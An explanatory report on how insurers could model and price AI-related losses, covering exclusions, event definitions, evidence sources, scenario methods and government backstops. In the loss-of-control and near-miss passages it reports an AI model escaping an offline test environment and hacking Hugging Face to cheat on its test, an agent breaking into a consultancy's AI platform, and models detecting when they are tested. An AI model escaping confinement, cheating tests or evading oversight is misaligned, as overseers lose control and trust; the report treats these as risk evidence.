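One incident may also fall under several policies. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at an important provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies but did not specify which ones, according to Hinton (2026) in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*. CyberCube likewise gives insurers a blank grid of its six families against types of policy, where they can mark each combination as covered,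 silent or excluded.

Leung and colleagues filled in a larger grid of 55 AI threats by 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They worked mainly from public descriptions, so the grid shows what insurers say they cover, not what they would pay. None of the products covers an upstream failure that causes losses for many insurers at once.

The grid also shows that coverage can depend heavily on how a clause is read. A standard US exclusion for general liability policies removes cover for losses "arising out of" generative AI. Leung and colleagues judged that it clearly excludes only three of the 55 threats, but they expect a broad reading to exclude many more. A modeller would have to guess which reading the courts will prefer, and the same guess would apply to every policy with that wording.

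Some AI policies exclude failures at the customer's model provider. If all 400 policies in the example had this exclusion, the outage would still cause $60 million of damage, but the insurer would owe nothing. An insurer's modelled loss could therefore be very low even if the risk to its customers was high. The exclusion is also hard to apply when a model gives a wrong answer. The provider's model may have caused the error, or the customer may have set it up badly, and without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell which.

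Deductibles, limits and reinsurance may apply per event, so the insurer also has to know what counts as one event. Suppose its reinsurance covers the cost of any event above $10 million. If the 200 claims from the outage are one event, the insurer pays $10 million and the reinsurer pays $50 million. If each claim is a separate event, none exceeds $10 million, and the insurer pays the whole $60 million.

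A similar question arose after September 2001, when insurers and the owners of the Twin Towers disputed whether the attacks were one event or two. Billions of dollars depended on the answer. Courts often consider how close together losses were in time and place. This test works poorly for AI, because one faulty set of training data could cause similar errors in many countries over several months. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts should state in advance whether such errors count as a single loss.

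### Lawsuits, attacks and loss of control

Provider outages suit the template best. They have a start and an end, they affect an identifiable group of customers, and a firm's losses mostly stop when the service returns.

In a **liability wave**, the event is a court ruling or new legal theory that applies to everyone who did the same thing, wherever they are. A modeller could list possible rulings and use a model like Verisk's to divide the damages. But the claims might arrive over many years and involve policies sold long before the ruling. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability market close to collapse in the 1980s. The number of plaintiffs may also grow after the first successful case, whereas property modellers can treat the number of buildings in a storm's path as fixed.

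For **AI-enabled attacks**, the template has the same weaknesses as terrorism models, because attackers adapt. A map of which firms use AI also helps little, since the victims may not use it. In early 2026 an attacker with AI tools broke into more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries, mostly by finding exposed ones with weak passwords. The relevant exposure was the devices and their passwords, which cyber models can already partly track.

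The frequency could also jump when a developer releases a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An insurer that set its prices in March would have assumed that attackers had no such tool. Hurricane models can also become outdated, but more slowly, because the climate changes gradually.

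**Loss of control** means that an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they can't stop it. Modellers can study smaller incidents. In July 2026 an OpenAI model that was supposed to be confined to an offline test environment escaped through unknown software flaws and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, looking for information that would help it cheat on the test. A modeller could record the system's permissions, its escape route and the cost of the clean-up. But nobody has a damage curve that runs from an incident like this to one that people can't stop, and there is no obvious measure for the curve's horizontal axis.

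The financial module would also stop being useful. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover, with some strain, AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but that governments would have to bear most of the cost of anything much larger. Anthropic warns in the filing for its share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings, so the warning is not evidence that a catastrophe is probable. The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other companies' losses without limit, so a modeller can't calculate a maximum loss from them.

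Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, but argue that insurers could still help control that risk by covering smaller disasters correlated with it. Someone would have to decide which disasters those are before modeling them.

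## The evidence available for an AI model, and the dispute over its use

AI has no equivalent of the hurricane record. A modeller would have to estimate the frequency and cost of failures from incident reports, lawsuits, outages, near misses, safety tests and expert opinion. These sources are much more informative about what a failure costs than about how often to expect a large one.

### Incidents, lawsuits and outages

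Academic groups and non-profits keep public databases of AI incidents. Trout and colleagues combined these with lawsuits and other public records into an index that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. AI usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell about 80% over the two years.

Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy, and cover too short a period, to support strong conclusions. Although the ratio fell, the number of incidents quadrupled, so an insurer that based its premiums on each customer's revenue could have faced four times as many claims with little extra income. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend basing premiums on AI usage.

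The public databases rarely give costs in dollars. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, says it can also be hard to tell whether AI caused an incident. Lists of software vulnerabilities, for example, usually don't record AI's role even when other sources confirm it. As more criminals use AI, researchers will find it harder to estimate how many attacks would have happened without it.

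Lawsuits give better cost figures, but many end in private settlements, often years after the incident. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Insurers can also estimate costs from similar losses that didn't involve AI, since a leaked customer file costs about the same whether an employee or a chatbot leaked it. They can't estimate frequency this way, because a chatbot may leak files much more or less often than an employee.

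Failures of ordinary software are probably the best guide to accumulation. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Trout and colleagues put the US losses in the tens of billions of dollars. An insurer can use this event to check its estimates of how many customers share a supplier and how quickly they recover. But it is only one event, and the crashes were obvious, whereas a faulty AI agent may go on making mistakes unnoticed.

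AI providers don't yet have the big cloud companies' record of reliability, so a modeller could collect many short outages and fit a curve to their lengths. The curve would be a poor guide to long outages if those have different causes. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for weeks in 2026, and Trout and colleagues report that national security concerns have helped to delay or prevent wider releases of such powerful models. A modeller can't use hour-long technical faults to estimate how often a government will intervene.

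### Near misses and safety tests

Near misses can reveal a type of failure before it causes a catastrophe. In one, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. In another, described by Trout and colleagues, an AI agent took less than two hours to gain access to the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform, where it could rewrite the platform's instructions. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce.

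To estimate the frequency of disasters from near misses, a modeller needs to know how often a near miss would become a disaster. Suppose AI systems escape from tests ten times a year. If one escape in 100 would cause a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If only one in 10,000 would, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and the ten escapes are consistent with either rate.

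The count also depends on how much developers test and disclose, so the most careful developer could appear the most dangerous. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputation, and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and set up an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

Jackson and colleagues consider safety and capability tests better evidence of what an AI system can do than of how often people will use that ability to cause harm. Some systems can also tell when they are being tested, and many of the best systems now score close to the maximum on older tests.

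Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to get from test scores to losses. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Experts estimate these numbers first without AI, then for an AI system with a particular test score. An invented example shows the calculation:

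| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $22.5 million |

In practice the experts give ranges, and a simulation combines them into a distribution of losses. The test score is measured, but the rise from 2% to 3% is the experts' judgement, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual AI losses to check it against.

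The result can also depend heavily on whether the steps of an attack succeed independently of each other. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the same AI skill decides all five, they succeed or fail together, and the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at one step will often be good at the others.

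### Estimating disasters that have not happened

Each year the US Treasury asks terrorism insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. In one exercise a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the description gave the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing something similar for AI, over and over:

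1. A team writes a detailed story of an AI disaster, including the actions that could have prevented it.
2. Underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate the disaster's frequency and cost.
3. The organisers add these estimates to those for disasters that have already happened, and publish the story and the new total.
4. The team writes another story.

Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each new story moves a disaster from the last group to the second. They represent the losses with a compound Poisson process:

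X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, which arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each Z is the cost of one disaster. If the average cost is ξ, the expected loss is λξ a year, as in an event loss table. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Disaster | Annual frequency | Average cost | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types already seen | 0.5 | $20 million | $10 million |
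| Imagined disaster A | 0.01 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Imagined disaster B | 0.002 | $10 billion | $20 million |

An analyst who counted only past disasters would estimate losses of $10 million a year instead of $40 million. Carpenter and colleagues assume that such an analyst would still include some share π of the $30 million in imagined losses. If π is 40%, the estimate is $22 million, which is $18 million too low.

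But Carpenter and colleagues measure this shortfall against the underwriters' estimates, not the true risk. If the underwriters make disaster B ten times too frequent, the analyst who ignored it could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues accept that there is "no reality check" on an imagined loss. They allow for errors in the cost estimates but assume that these average out to zero, which is doubtful if the underwriters have all read the same few studies.

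The Treasury's exercise is also a precedent for only half of the process, because the Treasury asks insurers for the cost of the attack but not its probability. A detailed story has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so an underwriter must estimate how often a group of similar events will occur. Two underwriters could define that group differently, and an underwriter using overlapping stories could count the same disaster twice. The process therefore seems more useful for finding overlooked losses than for pricing them.

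Jackson and colleagues discuss checks that modellers can run without data from real catastrophes, such as changing one input to see how much the result moves or comparing models built by different teams. Two models might give different figures for the annual damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. A regulator could use that ranking to choose a safeguard, but an insurer couldn't use it to set a premium. As with Florida's hurricane models, the teams could also agree because they made the same mistake.

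Some researchers use AI systems in place of scarce human experts, which makes the estimates cheaper to repeat. But AI systems trained on similar text may make the same errors. Jackson and colleagues also worry about relying on AI systems to judge the risks of AI.

### The nuclear and cyber precedents

Supporters of AI insurance argue that insurers have managed with this little evidence before. Trout and colleagues cite the 1970s, when nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, or one every four years for 100 reactors. A government report from the time estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for 100 reactors. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

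The government's figure matches the one in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke accidents down into chains of failures and multiplied the probabilities of those failures. Jackson and colleagues name that study as an inspiration for AI risk models. If the comparison is fair, the nuclear case supports experienced underwriters' judgement, but it is also a reason for caution about the kind of detailed model that AI researchers are now adapting.

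The nuclear precedent has limits. An estimate can be the right order of magnitude and still make a premium several times too high or too low. Nuclear insurers sent engineers to inspect reactors, which change far more slowly than AI systems. The Price-Anderson Act also limits private insurers' share to roughly the first $500 million of an accident's cost, so they have never had to estimate the cost of the worst possible meltdown.

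Trout and colleagues also argue that insurers can make a new technology safer. American anaesthetists and their insurers began studying malpractice claims together to find out what was going wrong. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training probably contributed to the fall as well.

Sceptics such as Schwarcz and Wolff (*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025) point instead to cyber insurance, which has a weak record of improving security. Trout and colleagues concede that most scholars share this view. They add that insurance can encourage crime, for instance if attackers expect insured victims to pay larger ransoms. Estimates of the share of all cyber losses that insurance covers range from 1% to 10%.

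Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in) a standard precaution. But Trout and colleagues think insurers could have promoted it much earlier if competition for customers hadn't weakened their demands.

*AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that cyber insurers repeatedly mispriced their policies because they didn't know what led to large losses. It also predicts that AI insurance will never pay out to any customer. The cyber record doesn't support that prediction, since the post says mispricing often drained insurers' reserves, which means they were paying claims.

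The cyber record is fairly good evidence against relying on insurers to make AI safe. It is weaker evidence against modelling AI losses, because an insurer can price a risk without being able to reduce it, as hurricane insurers do. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. They disclose this, but it is still a reason to test their more optimistic claims independently.

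### Can a model keep up with AI?

A model built on last year's insurance claims may describe AI systems that few people still use. Trout and colleagues accept this, which is why they want insurers to rely on regular tests. Rapid change also helps, because developers often replace faulty software within months, before hidden faults can build up for decades as they did with asbestos. A modeller could also update some parts of the model more often than others. The list of firms that depend on each provider might need monthly updates, while the cost of an hour without customer service changes slowly.

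Attackers who adapt are harder to model. Most of the models Jackson and colleagues reviewed represent one fixed attack against fixed defences. Modellers could simulate both sides reacting to each other, but would then have to estimate many more numbers. In an interview with EconoFact (2026), Wolff gives the example of someone taking control of many self-driving cars and crashing them deliberately. Insurers can't estimate how likely this is from ordinary accident records. They could still count the cars that run the same software and limit their total cover for them, as terrorism insurers do for buildings around one site.

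An AI failure could also cause losses everywhere at once, as a pandemic does, so a reinsurer couldn't offset losses in one region with premiums from another. This would make cover more expensive, but insurers could still offer it unless the potential loss exceeded the capital that investors would provide.

The objection is correct for the worst losses. Noema points out that nobody could bring a lawsuit after human extinction, and that damages for a million deaths would exceed any plausible insurance policy. At $5 million per death, the damages would be $5 trillion. Insurers cannot price such a loss, but they can still price a policy that pays up to $50 million.

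### Insured losses and harm to society

An insurer with 400 policies, each limited to $5 million, can lose at most $2 billion, whether a disaster costs $3 billion or $3 trillion. Its model needs to estimate the chance of reaching those limits, but not the harm beyond them. A government deciding whether to allow a dangerous AI system needs to know about the harm beyond those limits too.

Even a model that predicts insured losses perfectly can miss most of the harm. COVID-19 cost the world's non-life insurers perhaps $40 billion to $60 billion, which is less than 1% of the more than $10 trillion that Trout and colleagues estimate for direct health-related losses in the United States alone.

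Jackson, Murray, Carpenter and their colleagues are mainly trying to estimate harm to society. Murray and colleagues want to be able to say, for example, that an AI system with a certain test score will probably cause over $1 billion of damage a year. An insurer couldn't use that figure without working out which policies would pay. A regulator shouldn't take a low insurance premium as evidence that an AI system is safe, because the policy may exclude the worst outcomes.

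Similarly, an AI company with $100 billion of assets can lose no more than that, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $100 billion or $10 trillion. Compulsory insurance could make the company consider harm beyond its own assets, but only up to the policy limit.

### Exclusions, mutuals and government backstops

For now, insurers mostly control AI risk by excluding it or limiting payouts. The standard US exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and several large insurers have written their own. State regulators have approved more than 80% of these exclusions, according to Trout and colleagues.

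Insurers are cautious partly because they can see little of how their customers use AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls this the most fundamental problem. It cites a 2025 assessment in which generative AI failed three of the industry's nine usual tests of insurability and had difficulty with five others.

By contrast, several start-ups, including Armilla AI and Testudo, help insurers price AI risk and offer dedicated cover, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Their market is still small. Trout and colleagues report coverage limits of up to $50 million, which they consider 10 to 100 times too low for the largest businesses. They think cover in the billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards, but cyber insurers were slow to do either.

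A low limit protects an insurer that doesn't trust its estimate of the frequency, but it leaves customers to bear the rest of the loss. Several proposals for larger disasters borrow from nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make developers of the most advanced AI solely liable for catastrophic harm, up to a fixed limit, even if nobody could prove negligence, and would require them to buy insurance. Insurers could then spend less effort predicting whom a court would blame. However, Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for strict liability leaves out how expanding liability affects insurance.

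Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, through which AI developers would cover each other. The members would understand the technology and have a reason to inspect one another, but there would be few of them to share a large loss. In the nuclear scheme, the industry shares roughly $13 billion of losses beyond what private insurers cover, or nearly $140 million for each of about 95 reactors. Five AI developers sharing the same sum would each have to pay $2.6 billion, possibly just after the disaster had damaged all their businesses.

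The government would cover losses beyond the mutual's limit. If AI had the same layers of coverage as nuclear power, a $20 billion disaster would cost private insurers $0.5 billion, developers $13 billion and the government $6.5 billion. The government could charge for this guarantee and make it conditional on safety requirements. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI systems, which they couldn't get elsewhere.

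The design of a backstop affects how careful companies are. Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest net income, but Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism backstop, which they call a straight subsidy, has encouraged carelessness. To charge AI developers a fair price, the government would need its own estimate of how often losses would be large enough to reach its layer. The evidence for that estimate is weaker than the evidence about the smaller losses that private insurers would cover.
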